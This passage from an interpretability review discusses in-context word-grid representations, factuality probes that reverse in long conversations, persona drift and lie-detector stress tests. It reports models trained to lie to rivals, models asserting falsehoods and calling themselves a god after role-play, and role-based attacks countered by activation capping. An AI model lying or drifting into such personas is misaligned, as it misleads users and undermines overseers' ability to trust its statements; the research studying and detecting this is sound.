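Arditi argues that previous-token heads create the map by accident, which would explain why it appears even if the model isn't using it. Each time "apple" occurs, these heads mix something from the previous word into its representation. On a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so averaging over many occurrences gives "apple" plus a blend of all its neighbours. The averages for two adjacent words therefore each contain part of the other word.

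The effect is easy to calculate for four words on a ring, numbered 1 to 4 in order. Give them the vectors

e₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0), e₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0), e₃ = (0, 0, 1, 0), e₄ = (0, 0, 0, 1)

The squared distance between any two of these is 1 + 1 = 2, so the vectors contain no information about the ring. Now replace each vector by half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour:

v₁ = (½, ¼, 0, ¼)
v₂ = (¼, ½, ¼, 0)
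v₃ = (0, ¼, ½, ¼)
v₄ = (¼, 0, ¼, ½)

The neighbours v₁ and v₂ differ by ¼ in all four entries, so their squared distance is 4·(1/16) = 0.25. The opposite words v₁ and v₃ differ by ½ in two entries, so their squared distance is 2·(1/4) = 0.5. Both distances have fallen from 2. The four points now form a square with sides of 0.5 and the words in the right order around it, so PCA would show the ring exactly.

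The Dirichlet energy falls from 16 to 2, partly because all the distances shrink. But it also falls as a share of all squared distances, from two thirds to one half. The calculation only combines each vector with its neighbours, without predicting a next word or representing the ring as a whole.

Arditi did the same with the 4-by-4 grid, starting from 16 random vectors, each with 4,096 entries, and adding to each vector the average of its neighbours. After just one round, PCA showed a clear grid. Llama's activations also showed signs of mixing. When "math" followed "plane", its activation tended to lie between the averages for "plane" and "math", and when it followed "egg", between those for "egg" and "math". If the context had simply given "math" a new place on a map, there would be no obvious reason for its activation to depend on which neighbour came just before it.

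Arditi acknowledges two gaps in this account. A real head can't add an exact copy of the previous token's vector, because it passes the vector through a matrix that keeps only some of its dimensions. The account also doesn't explain why the grid becomes visible only after many tokens, since previous-token heads work from the start of the text.

Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), two of whom also worked on the original experiment, had already published a theory that may fill the second gap, in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. They assume that attention heads average over certain groups of tokens, such as all earlier occurrences of the current word's neighbours. Early in a walk, a word has appeared next to few of its neighbours, and not in the right proportions. With more context the averages stabilise, and each layer then averages the results of the previous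 layer.

Repeated averaging weakens patterns that change sharply between neighbours more than patterns that vary gradually across the map. On the ring of four, the pattern +1, −1, +1, −1 disappears after one round of mixing, while +1, +1, −1, −1 is only halved. Yang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the gradual patterns come to dominate as the context and the number of layers grow. PCA shows these gradual patterns as a grid.

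On this theory, averaging is enough to lower the energy, so the model doesn't need to be searching for a low-energy arrangement, as Park and colleagues had suggested it was. The theory also suggests why the words' ordinary meanings fade from the plots. On a randomly filled grid, whether a word is a fruit varies from one neighbour to the next, so averaging weakens that distinction. The proof assumes the attention patterns and simplifies the rest of the network, but the assumed patterns accounted for more than 70% of the attention connections in a real model.

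### Tests that interfere with the map

Later layers could use the map even if it arises by accident. Park and colleagues tested whether they do by taking the activation of the last word in the context and replacing its first two principal components with those of another word on the map. They then checked whether the model predicted that other word's neighbours. On rings, its top prediction was such a neighbour in 61% of cases, compared with 20% when they changed nothing. On grids, the figures were 57% and 17%. Replacing three components raised the rates to 77% on rings and 68% on grids, while adding a random vector had no real effect.

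The components clearly influence predictions, but they distinguish the words from one another as well as placing them on a map. Giving "apple" the coordinates of "sand" makes its activation more like that of "sand", and an induction circuit might then copy whatever followed "sand" earlier in the context.

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, took the opposite approach and removed a three-dimensional subspace containing most of the map from the activations. Ransome had extracted this subspace from ten runs with the same words in the same places. Removing it reduced accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing a random three-dimensional subspace left accuracy at 89.7%.

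Perhaps this removed only some of what the previous-token heads contribute, so Ransome combined the two interventions. Accuracy was 28% with the 32 strongest of these heads removed, and fell to 20%, barely above chance, when the subspace was deleted as well. Ransome concludes that the heads are mainly responsible for the model's accuracy and that the geometry is part of how they work, not a by-product. That seems plausible, though the earlier doubt still applies. A subspace in which the words differ strongly probably helps the model tell them apart, and a copying circuit that confuses words will make mistakes whether or not the model uses a map.

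Ransome also compared the subspaces from different runs and found them very similar when the words kept their places on the grid, but almost unrelated when the same words moved to new places. This fits neighbour mixing, in which a word's activation depends on which words it has stood next to. It also means directions fitted to one layout are of little use for another, so a researcher would have to refit them for every new context.

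In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a mixture of walks on a 16-word grid and a 16-word ring. When the grid and the ring used the same words and contributed equally to the mixture, PCA showed both layouts at once, in directions at right angles to each other. They argue that a copying circuit would have produced a single blend.

It isn't obvious that it would, because under neighbour mixing a word's average contains both its grid neighbours and its ring neighbours, and the two contributions could easily vary along different directions. The measurements are also less clear than the plots. The researchers' normalized Dirichlet energy for the ring went from 0.785 in short contexts to 0.828 (±0.076) in long ones, though it should have fallen if neighbours were moving closer together.

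They intervened using pairs of prompts that ended on the same word, one from a grid and one from a ring. While the model processed the ring prompt, they replaced the final token's activation with the one from the grid prompt. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the full preference for grid neighbours, the effect was 0.60 at layer 16 and 0.99 at layer 30. The effect at layer 30 is unsurprising on any theory, because only one layer remains after it (the numbering starts at 0) and the activation must already contain most of the prediction.

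The effect extended to grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the ring prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was not merely replaying pairs. But the transplanted activation came from the grid prompt, where those pairs could occur, so the model may have copied them there before the transplant.

The steering result is harder to explain away. The researchers subtracted the average activation in ring contexts from the average in grid contexts and added five times the difference to activations in new ring contexts. This produced 45% of the full shift towards grid neighbours, while random vectors of the same length and vectors computed from shuffled labels produced almost none. Llama's activations therefore contain a direction that separates grids from rings and affects its predictions. The same vector was much less effective on individual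 pairs that hadn't appeared in the context. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the overall structure operate side by side.

### Predicting pairs that never occurred

A model can't copy a pair that the context doesn't contain, so withholding some pairs is a more direct test. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) built a 4-by-4 grid in which each position stood for four related words, such as four animals or four foods. At each step of a walk between positions, the text showed one of the current position's four words at random. They left out certain pairs of words from neighbouring positions, then presented those pairs at the end.

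The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 gave the missing words higher scores than words from non-neighbouring positions. This preference was weaker than for pairs that had appeared in the context, but far stronger than at the start of the walk. This is the best evidence against the simplest version of the copying account.

A looser kind of copying might still be enough. If the context often has an animal followed by a food, an attention head that matches similar words as well as identical ones could predict a food after any animal. The model would then have learned which categories follow each other, and not just which words do, but it still wouldn't have a map. Using unrelated words at each position would make the test harder to pass this way.

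Another of their tests is less informative than it looks. In an ordinary word grid, they let the final five-word walk appear once earlier in the context, which made almost no difference. They infer that the model doesn't rely on copying alone. But a long walk already contains most of those five words' adjacent pairs many times, so one more appearance shouldn't help a circuit that copies pairs.

### Using the map for something else

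Even if the model has a map, it may not be able to use it for anything besides continuing the walk. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation deployable in a context if it helps cause the model's response there, and inert if researchers can decode it but the model doesn't use it. They tested three chat versions of Gemma 3, along with OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion weights.

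The first experiment varied little besides where the walk appeared. In one condition, the walk was in the model's own unfinished reply, so the next token continued it. In the other, it was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply. The activations reflected the map about equally well in both conditions, but the models reliably named a valid neighbour when continuing their own text and struggled when answering the user.

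The copying account predicts this result. In a reply to the user, the token just before the answer is part of the chat format, not a word from the walk. An induction circuit that looks up what followed this token earlier will retrieve nothing useful, however good the map is.

The second experiment tested knowledge of the map's layout. After the walk, the model saw examples of a rule, such as pairs in which the second word lies two places below the first, and then had to complete the pair for a new word. The best results were around 40%, on the 4-by-4 grid. That is well above the 6% expected from picking one of the 16 words at random, but a model could score about 33% without applying the rule. When the rule was one step down, it could choose any of the new word's neighbours from the walk. When the rule was two steps down, the six examples used 12 of the 16 words, so it could pick one of the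 three words not yet mentioned.

The rule itself wasn't the main difficulty, since some models got more than 75% right on the same grid when Lepori and colleagues stated the position of every word explicitly. The researchers also found that activations for the words inside the examples matched the map less well than activations for the same words in the walk. The arrangement seems to have depended more on the walk than on the words. Mixing would also explain this, because in a list of examples the token before a word is no longer its neighbour on the map.

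GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did better when the words lay on a line but still mostly failed on grids. These scores are probably out of date, since OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models. The scores are also weak evidence about activations, because a model that reasons in writing can put the map into its context as text.

Other relational tasks suggest that models can use structure without having a single map of it. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models answered multi-step questions mainly by representing relationships separately and combining them as needed. A picture of all the words at once might not show that ability.

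### Contexts that straighten activations and contexts that don't

Researchers who find a geometric change in one kind of context may be tempted to treat it as the signature of in-context learning in general. Hosseini and colleagues examined one candidate, straightening. They treat the activations x₁, x₂, x₃, … of successive tokens at one layer as points on a path. The step from one point to the next is v_k = x_{k+1} − x_k, and the bend between two steps is the angle

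c_k = arccos( v_k·v_{k+1} / (‖v_k‖·‖v_{k+1}‖) )

For the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) the angle is 0°, and if the third point is (1, 1) instead, it is 90°. Straightening is the average angle at the first layer minus the average angle at a later one. The idea behind the measure is that a straight path is easy to extend, so straightening its activations might help a model predict the next token.

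In ordinary stories, the middle layers of Gemma 2 straightened the path considerably, and much less so when the researchers shuffled the words. On a 6-by-6 grid of words, straightening increased as the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens. Its correlation with the scores that the model gave to valid neighbours was 0.99. (That correlation rests on five context lengths, and any two quantities that rise steadily with context will correlate strongly.)

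The pattern did not hold when the model learned from question-and-answer examples, such as "Q: Latvia, A: Riga". The fixed formatting between question and answer became straighter with every example. The questions became less straight after the first example, and the answers showed no consistent change, even though the researchers included only cases the model got right. With riddles, eight examples made the list of options straighter and the answers less straight.

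Straightening therefore seems to track how predictable the form of a text is. It rises with the model's success when the task is to continue a sequence, but it doesn't reflect whatever the model does to produce "Riga" from "Latvia". Hosseini and colleagues didn't intervene on straightening, so even for grids nobody knows whether it helps the model predict.

### When an arrangement is a change in concepts

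Park and colleagues are right that the context changes how the activations for "apple" and "bird" relate to each other. By the definition used here, that is a reorganization, at least of the averages. A picture of a grid can't support the stronger claim that the words have acquired new meanings inside the model, because the ring of four shows that mixing with neighbours is enough to produce such a picture.

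If the context really changes a concept, the new arrangement should stay with the word. For example, if the context has turned "apple" into a place on a map, the activation of "apple" should still reflect that place after the walk ends and the word appears in a question or a new task. Lepori and colleagues' results mostly count against this, at least for the open models they tested.

The arrangement should also affect predictions that the model can't make by copying. A test could leave the pair "apple bird" out of a walk on unrelated words, keep the walk short enough that the pair might be missing by chance, and check whether the model still gives "bird" a higher probability after "apple" than it gives to distant words. If it does, moving "apple" elsewhere on the map should remove the preference. The intervention would have to preserve the information about which word the model is reading,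 but no intervention on word maps has yet cleanly separated a word's position from its identity.

Until somebody does this, copying with some help from the geometry looks like the best explanation of the grid experiments. Ransome's deletion and the withheld pairs make it less likely that the geometry is purely a by-product, but neither result requires "apple" to mean anything new. This conclusion doesn't carry over to every context. For instance, the factuality directions that reverse during a conversation would need a different explanation, because ordinary dialogue doesn't keep placing the same few words side by side.

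## Factuality directions that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues used short questions to find a factuality direction in Gemma 3, then tracked it through whole conversations. One conversation was about chakras, the energy centres of the body in some Indian spiritual traditions. By the end, false answers to questions about chakras scored higher along the direction than true ones, while scores for answers to basic science questions had hardly changed. There are at least three possible explanations: the direction may have stopped encoding factuality, the model may now treat the claims about chakras as true, or the direction may depend on the role the model is playing.

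### Comparing the two answers to a question

The researchers fitted the probe on generic questions, whose answers shouldn't depend on the conversation. Most were about basic facts, and some were about the model itself, such as "Are you a large language model?" For each conversation, they also prepared questions on its topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). They inserted each question with each of its two answers at successive points, so they could track both kinds of question from an empty context to the end of the conversation.

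Let φ(q, a) be the probe's score, w·h + b, for answer a to question q. Let a⁺ be the factual answer and a⁻ the other one. The margin score adds up the differences over all questions:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

If "No" scores 2 on the question about sound in a vacuum and "Yes" scores −1.5, that question contributes 3.5 to the margin. If a long conversation adds 3 to both scores, the contribution is still 3.5. A shift that a new threshold could correct therefore doesn't change the margin. The margin becomes negative only if false answers outscore true ones on average.

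The constant b cancels in the subtraction, leaving w·(h⁺ − h⁻) for each question, where h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations for the two answers. The researchers keep w fixed during a conversation, so every change in the margin comes from a change in h⁺ − h⁻.

### Opposite day

The first test was a short game. The user announces that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The scripted model replies that it won't do that, since today is not opposite day. It then gives two false answers: that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica, and that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun.

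Lampinen and colleagues tested a probe fitted on questions with no other context. After the announcement, it separated true from false answers much less well, and after the two examples, false answers scored higher than true ones. A direction for ethics, fitted to yes/no questions about right and wrong, also reversed. The model followed the context in its own answers too, getting only 11.8% of general factual questions right, compared with 99% in an empty context.

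This doesn't show that the game changed how the model represents truth, because the probe may have had poor construct validity, meaning that it didn't accurately measure the concept it was meant to measure. A maths exam full of long word problems partly measures reading, but nobody would notice in a class where the best readers are also the best at maths. Similarly, the factual answer to an ordinary question is usually also the appropriate one, so a probe fitted to such questions could be measuring either. The two differ in the earlier example of a game with false answers.

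Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game that produces this ambiguity exactly. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and flip for a rival. The true bit and the required answer are therefore opposites on rival prompts but identical on ally prompts, where fitting a probe to one is the same calculation as fitting it to the other. Jayabahu scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal). If a probe fitted on ally prompts has an AUROC of p for the true bit on rival prompts, it must have an AUROC of 1 − p for the required answer on those prompts.

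A version of Gemma 2 trained on the game with reinforcement learning lied to rivals every time, and p was 0.006. A probe fitted on ally and rival prompts together reached 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still contained the true bit, although this may only have been a copy of the number in the prompt.

Lampinen and colleagues addressed the ambiguity similarly, by refitting their probe with an opposite-day version of every generic training question, still labelled by its real answer. The probe could then no longer succeed by detecting the answer the user wants. They used this more robust direction in all their later experiments. If it also reversed, a simple confusion between "factual" and "appropriate here" couldn't fully explain the reversal.

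### Conversations that turn the margin negative

One test conversation, from published research by Shanahan and Singler, is about the model's own consciousness. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma wrote neither script, but the researchers replayed both as though it had, inserting its name where needed.

In both conversations the margin for questions on the topic turned negative, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly where it was. The model's own answers changed in a similar pattern. The table gives the share that were factual:

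| Questions | Empty context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The chakra conversation is a clearer case than the one about whether language models could have experiences. People disagree about that question, so scoring "No" as the factual answer means taking a side.

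The researchers chose a layer for the probe by checking how well it classified generic questions held out from fitting, in an empty context, on opposite day and in the long conversations. This favored a layer where generic facts survive, which may exaggerate their stability. But the researchers found the same ordering of conditions across the later layers, from about layer 24, where factuality first becomes reliably decodable, so the choice of layer probably didn't create the contrast between generic and topical questions.

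When the researchers reused the user's messages from the consciousness conversation but let Gemma write its own replies, its activations changed in much the same way as they did with a script from elsewhere. Replaying a script is therefore a fair substitute for letting the model write its own replies, at least in this case.

The margin can also switch back quickly. In a scripted debate between two copies of a language model about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the side that the model was playing. In another test, the researchers added one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation, in which the user revealed that it was an evaluation and the model criticized its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions recovered considerably but didn't become positive. The margin for generic questions shrank at the same time, even though the model still answered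 94.8% of them correctly.

Stories changed the factuality scores much less than conversations did. The scores barely changed after the model had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun. They changed somewhat more after a story about a language model that has the same name as the tested model and becomes conscious. The effect seems to depend on whether the model has been making the claims in its own voice, as well as on their content.

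The 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 also showed reversals, though they were somewhat weaker. The 4-billion version showed little reliable change. Larger models may adapt more to their context, or the smallest one may make poor use of a long context. Either way, these results give no reason to expect the problem to disappear in better models.

Finding the direction without labels didn't make it more reliable. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction that consistently gives "Yes" and "No" answers to the same question opposite classifications, without using labels for which answer is right. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 directions that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly. After the conversations, these directions often classified the topical questions at or below chance accuracy. They also frequently failed on generic questions,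 which the logistic regression had classified well.

These findings rest on a small number of conversations, most of them chosen or written to provoke a change, and on one main concept, since the researchers tested ethics only in the opposite-day test. Outside the Gemma family, they replicated only the opposite-day result, in Qwen3 14B. That model got 52.2% of the consciousness questions right in an empty context, about chance, so there was no reliable baseline for measuring a reversal. The researchers also haven't established what mechanism inside the models causes the change.

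### A new meaning, a new belief or a role

Generic facts kept their place along the direction when the claims about chakras did not, so any change in the direction's meaning must be limited to certain questions. A change of meaning also does not easily explain why Gemma's accuracy fell to zero, since a model that still encoded the truth about chakras along another direction could have kept answering correctly.

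A negative margin can result from either a clean reversal or a large turn. Suppose that w = (1, 0) and that the difference h⁺ − h⁻ for some question is (2, 0), which contributes 2 to the margin. If the context turns this difference by 120°, it becomes about (−1, 1.73). The question now contributes −1, although the two activations are as far apart as before and most of the difference lies along a new axis. To tell which happened, researchers would have to refit a probe on the topical questions after the conversation and compare its direction with w.

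Context does rotate such differences. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured the angle between h⁺ − h⁻ with a relevant text in the context and h⁺ − h⁻ without it. They used four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and texts such as fact-checks and film synopses. The angle was near 90° in early layers, fell sharply towards the middle layers and never reached zero. Texts that contradicted what the model had learned in training rotated the difference further than texts that agreed with it. However, the texts were single passages rather than conversations, and the rotations fell short of a reversal.

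On the belief reading, the direction still encodes what the model treats as true, but the conversation has changed which claims those are. This explains both main findings. Gemma now treats the claims about chakras as true and answers accordingly, but has no reason to change what it treats as true about physics. The debate between the two copies is harder to explain, because the model's belief about its own consciousness would have to reverse with every message. This is possible in a transformer, which computes new activations for every token, but a state that depends so closely on whose turn it is lacks most of what people mean by a belief.

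Lampinen and colleagues favor the role-play interpretation, in which the model's activations depend on the role it is playing. A chakra guru can know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum, so the representations of generic facts don't change. But a guru who claims to be a god should answer questions about its identity differently, and accuracy on those questions did fall from 90% to 63.3%. Role-play also explains why stories have a weak effect, because a narrator can tell a story without asserting that its events happened.

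The competing idea that a conversation full of falsehoods puts the model in a general "false text" mode explains the results less well. Such a mode should affect every question, but Gemma still got 95% of the general facts right. The idea does have some theoretical appeal, because *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel et al.) traced truth directions to the tendency of true statements to occur together.

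The role-play reading also has a problem, because the direction can't simply track what the current role would say. On opposite day, the model's role is to assert falsehoods, yet the researchers fitted their probe to score true answers higher there. The direction may instead track what the character sincerely believes, which would fit both cases because someone playing opposite day knows the real answer and a guru believes the false one. Or refitting may have made the probe work for that particular game, while a long conversation makes it fail in some other way. If the direction encodes sincere belief within a role, the role-play and belief readings differ only in whether the model still represents the truth somewhere else while it plays the guru.

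### Truth under short role-play prompts

Later studies in 2026 looked for that, using short prompts rather than long conversations. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and more general characters from the past. They compared false statements the character would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light, with false statements the character would have rejected. With a detailed prompt, the model always identified itself as the character, but the role changed a truth probe's ratings far less than it changed what the model said. The probe rated the character's false beliefs slightly higher than the other falsehoods for all 15 characters, but still far below the true statements.

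von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, put probes from earlier research through a harder test. They gave three models one-line prompts for 15 characters, among them a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and collected their false answers. They then placed both the true and the false answer to each question under the same character's prompt, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognizing the prompt. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe that relies on asking the model "Did you lie?" fell from an AUROC of 0.901 to 0.328 when they made this change. Others barely changed.

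Their follow-up tests suggest that this happens because most of the earlier probes confounded truth with obeying instructions, much more than with what a character believes. In one test, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it, for example "(13)" against "[11]" when the prompt asks for square brackets. All but one of the probes tended to score the wrong answer higher, with AUROCs from 0.032 to 0.393. In another, the prompt mentions that the character privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 is 13, without telling the model to express it. All but one of the probes still tended to score the correct answer higher, and some separated correct from wrong answers perfectly.

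von Klinski and colleagues also trained a probe of their own on simple facts and on questions for which the prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer. This closely resembles the opposite-day refit. Under the character prompts it reached an AUROC of 0.976 in Llama, and it never fell below 0.900 in the other two models, one of which was the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 that reversed in the chakra conversation. So in at least one kind of role-play, Gemma's activations do keep true and false answers apart in the usual direction while the model asserts falsehoods.

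This supports the role-play explanation over the belief one, but it also makes the original result more puzzling. Two probes were built in similar ways for the same model, yet one kept working in role-play while the other reversed. A long conversation may affect the model differently from a one-line prompt, perhaps because the model has already made many false claims. The teams also measured different things. Lampinen's team read the activation at a bare "Yes" or "No", whereas von Klinski's team let the model write a sentence and read the activation at the marker that ends the reply, after the model had processed an explicit claim. Running von Klinski's probe on the chakra conversation would show which difference matters, and that team names long conversations as a subject for future work.

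### How a conversation changes the role

Role-play is a better explanation if ordinary conversations can move a model into a role without anyone asking for one. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found in *The Assistant Axis* that they can. The researchers prompted three open models to play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They then subtracted the mean over the roles from the average for the model's default behaviour, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Steering a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to take on other identities, and strong steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose similar to the end of the chakra conversation.

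They then had other language models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models being studied stayed near the assistant end in coding and writing conversations, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The researchers call this movement persona drift. The consciousness conversation belongs to the second group.

The content of the latest user message predicted much of where the next reply would lie on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 would be perfect prediction), but little of the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). A model may therefore stay in an unusual role mainly because the user keeps sending messages that call for it, rather than through the slow, cumulative process that the word "drift" suggests. That would fit the rapid swings in the debate and the partial recovery after one corrective exchange.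 It would also mean that a reversed factuality direction is more a response to what the user has just said than a permanent state.

Lu and colleagues also developed a way to hold a model near its default role, called activation capping. With v as the axis and τ as the lowest value allowed, it changes an activation to

h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

If v has length 1, h·v is 2 and τ is 5, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v, raising h·v to 5. If h·v is already above 5, the formula leaves h unchanged. Capping at several layers cut harmful replies to role-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. Capping would also be a good test of the role-play reading. If the role causes the reversal, capping during the chakra conversation should bring the margin back towards positive values. The role isn't the cause if the margin stays negative even when capping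 keeps the model in its assistant role.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a quantitative account of how context accumulates. They showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of an assistant answering questions as, say, a narcissist would, and measured the probability that the model's next answer fitted the same character. Their formula for the log-odds of such an answer is

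log-odds = b + γ·N^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the model's initial inclination, N is the number of examples, γ and α describe how much each further example adds, and m is the strength of a steering vector with effect a. If b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and there is no steering, the log-odds after 4 examples are −4 + 2 = −2, a probability of 12%. They rise to 0 (50%) after 16 examples and to 2 (88%) after 36. With steering that adds 2 to the log-odds, the model reaches 50% after 4 examples instead of 16.

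The formula predicted the model's average behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98. Under the formula, steadily accumulating evidence can leave answers almost unchanged for a while and then shift them within a few exchanges. The researchers call the log-odds a belief, but it is a belief about which character is speaking, so the account fits the role-play reading at least as well. It also doesn't cover everything that happens in a conversation, because the examples all pointed the same way, the model had only two kinds of answer to choose from, and the formula has no term for a user who suddenly asks the narcissist to reconsider.

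Models also tend to repeat behaviour they have already shown. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a model might refuse, give false information or agree with a user against the facts. They estimated the probability that a model would repeat a behaviour after showing it, and the probability that it would continue without the behaviour after not showing it. The two probabilities would add up to 1 if history made no difference. For refusals on one dataset, the sum was 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57, and the average over all datasets was 1.31. The sum tended to be larger when the angle between activations with and without the behaviour was wider (rank correlation 0.78).

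When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that neighbouring ones had unrelated topics, most of the persistence disappeared. This suggests another reason why generic facts survive a conversation about chakras: a question about sound in a vacuum changes the subject, and the habit may not carry over. But the unshuffled conversations placed similar questions next to each other, and a model might refuse two similar requests in a row even if its history had no influence. The researchers also ran a check, on Llama alone, that held the question fixed and varied only what came before. The probabilities from that check give sums between 1.03 and 1.20, so history still has an effect, but probably a smaller one than the headline figure suggests.

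### Steering at different points in a conversation

If context can reverse a probe's scores, it might also reverse the effect of a steering vector. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by fitting a separate direction at the token before the answer, because the activations they had been studying come after the answer and can't influence it. The new direction predicts whether the model is about to say "Yes". In an empty context, pushing activations along it made "Yes" more likely on questions about both consciousness and chakras. The same push still made "Yes" more likely after the consciousness conversation, but it made "No" more likely after the chakra conversation.

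This reversal contradicts the formula of Bigelow and colleagues if it is taken as a general law. In the formula, steering adds a·m to the log-odds whatever the context contains, so no positive a can make the same vector help in one context and hurt in another. However, their experiments used examples of a single character trait with short questions of the same form, and in that setting the effect was close to constant. Together, the two results suggest that steering is predictable while the context only adds evidence, but less predictable once the context has changed how the model relates a question to its answer. Since only one of Lampinen's two conversations reversed the effect, a successful test in one long context is weak evidence that steering will work in another.

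Length alone doesn't seem to cause such reversals. *VERS* (2026) describes vectors that suppress expressions of doubt in a model's written reasoning. The researchers added the vectors at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer, which removed 99 to 100% of the detected doubt at every position up to the 50th paragraph. The model worked on one task throughout, so no new role or topic could interfere.

Steering can also fail in long conversations without pushing the wrong way. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), researchers steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts over 20 turns and measured the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept. With a standard method, which uses the difference between two average activations, the share fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck in repetitive loops. With the researchers' own method, it fell only from 93% to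 80%. They had tuned every method on the first turn, so some of the decline may come from steering strengths that were too high for a long conversation. Lower strengths might prevent the loops, but if a vector pushes towards the wrong answer, as it did in the chakra conversation, they would only weaken that push.

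## Sparse autoencoders and activations that depend on earlier text

A probe or steering vector concerns one concept, so a researcher can retest it in a long conversation. A sparse autoencoder has tens of thousands of features, too many to recheck whenever contexts get longer. Lubana and colleagues argue that all of these features are suspect, because the usual training method treats each token's activation as independent of earlier ones, when real activations depend heavily on them. They are right that the assumption is false, but it is much less clear that it makes descriptions of individual features wrong.

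### Activations over the first 500 tokens

Lubana and colleagues gave texts from the Pile, a large public collection, to the two-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 and to Llama-3.1-8B. They wanted to know how many directions the activations use at each position. To find out, they rescaled every activation to length 1 and compared activations h and h′ from the same position in two different texts:

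dimension = 1 / average of (h·h′)²

If every activation pointed along one of k perpendicular directions, all equally common, two random activations would share a direction with probability 1/k, so the average would be 1/k and the dimension k. If all texts had the same activation at some position, the dimension there would be 1.

The dimension rose steadily with position. As a control, the researchers shuffled each text's activations among its positions, and the dimension then stayed almost constant across positions. Shuffling doesn't change the activations themselves, so the rise must come from where in the text they occur.

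A dimension of 100 could mean that each activation combines many directions, or that different texts use different directions. In the example with k directions, every activation consists of a single direction, however large k is. The measure therefore doesn't quite support Lubana and colleagues' conclusion that activations become "denser", meaning that each one takes more concepts to describe. Texts presumably resemble each other more at the start than after 500 tokens, so differences between texts could account for at least part of the rise in dimension.

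They also compared each activation with those 5 to 20 tokens earlier in the same text. In both models, the average similarity depended on the tokens' position as well as on the distance between them, so the activations were not stationary. (The control for this test replaces the similarities at each distance with their average, so it is stationary by construction.)

A weighted sum of the activations at the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the current activation. By chance, 500 random directions would account for only about 22% of the variance of a random vector in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions and about 12% in Llama's 4,096. The 80% figure doesn't mean that anyone could have predicted the activation in advance, because the calculation uses the current activation to choose the weights.

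### What the training objective assumes

The training loss of a sparse autoencoder sums a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty over all tokens. Statisticians often interpret such a loss as the negative logarithm of a probability. The penalty then expresses a prior, which is an assumption about the features made before seeing any activation.

Let S(1) and S(2) be the sums of all feature values at two tokens. The prior for both tokens together is proportional to

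exp(−λ·(S(1) + S(2))) = exp(−λ·S(1)) · exp(−λ·S(2))

Two random quantities are independent exactly when their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities, as it is here. No term involves both tokens, so the loss never reduces the penalty for using a feature because it was active one token earlier. The two factors also have the same form, so the expected number of active features is the same at token 5 and at token 5,000. Lubana and colleagues prove this for four common types of sparse autoencoder. In the type that keeps the K most active features, the rule fixes the number at K for every token.

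Data can override a prior, though, because the encoder computes a token's features from an activation that already contains information attention has brought in from the context. If a text is about Harry Potter for 300 tokens, a Harry Potter feature can be active at all of them.

In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) looked for this kind of persistence in ordinary dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Pythia-160M, a much smaller open model. When a feature was active at a token, they measured how strongly activations at later tokens pointed along that feature's direction. They scaled this value so that 1 is its level at the active token and 0 is the feature's average level. The value fell more slowly in natural documents than in documents the researchers had assembled from unrelated sentences. Directions from an ordinary dictionary therefore carry information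 about the wider document, even though the training loss does not account for it.

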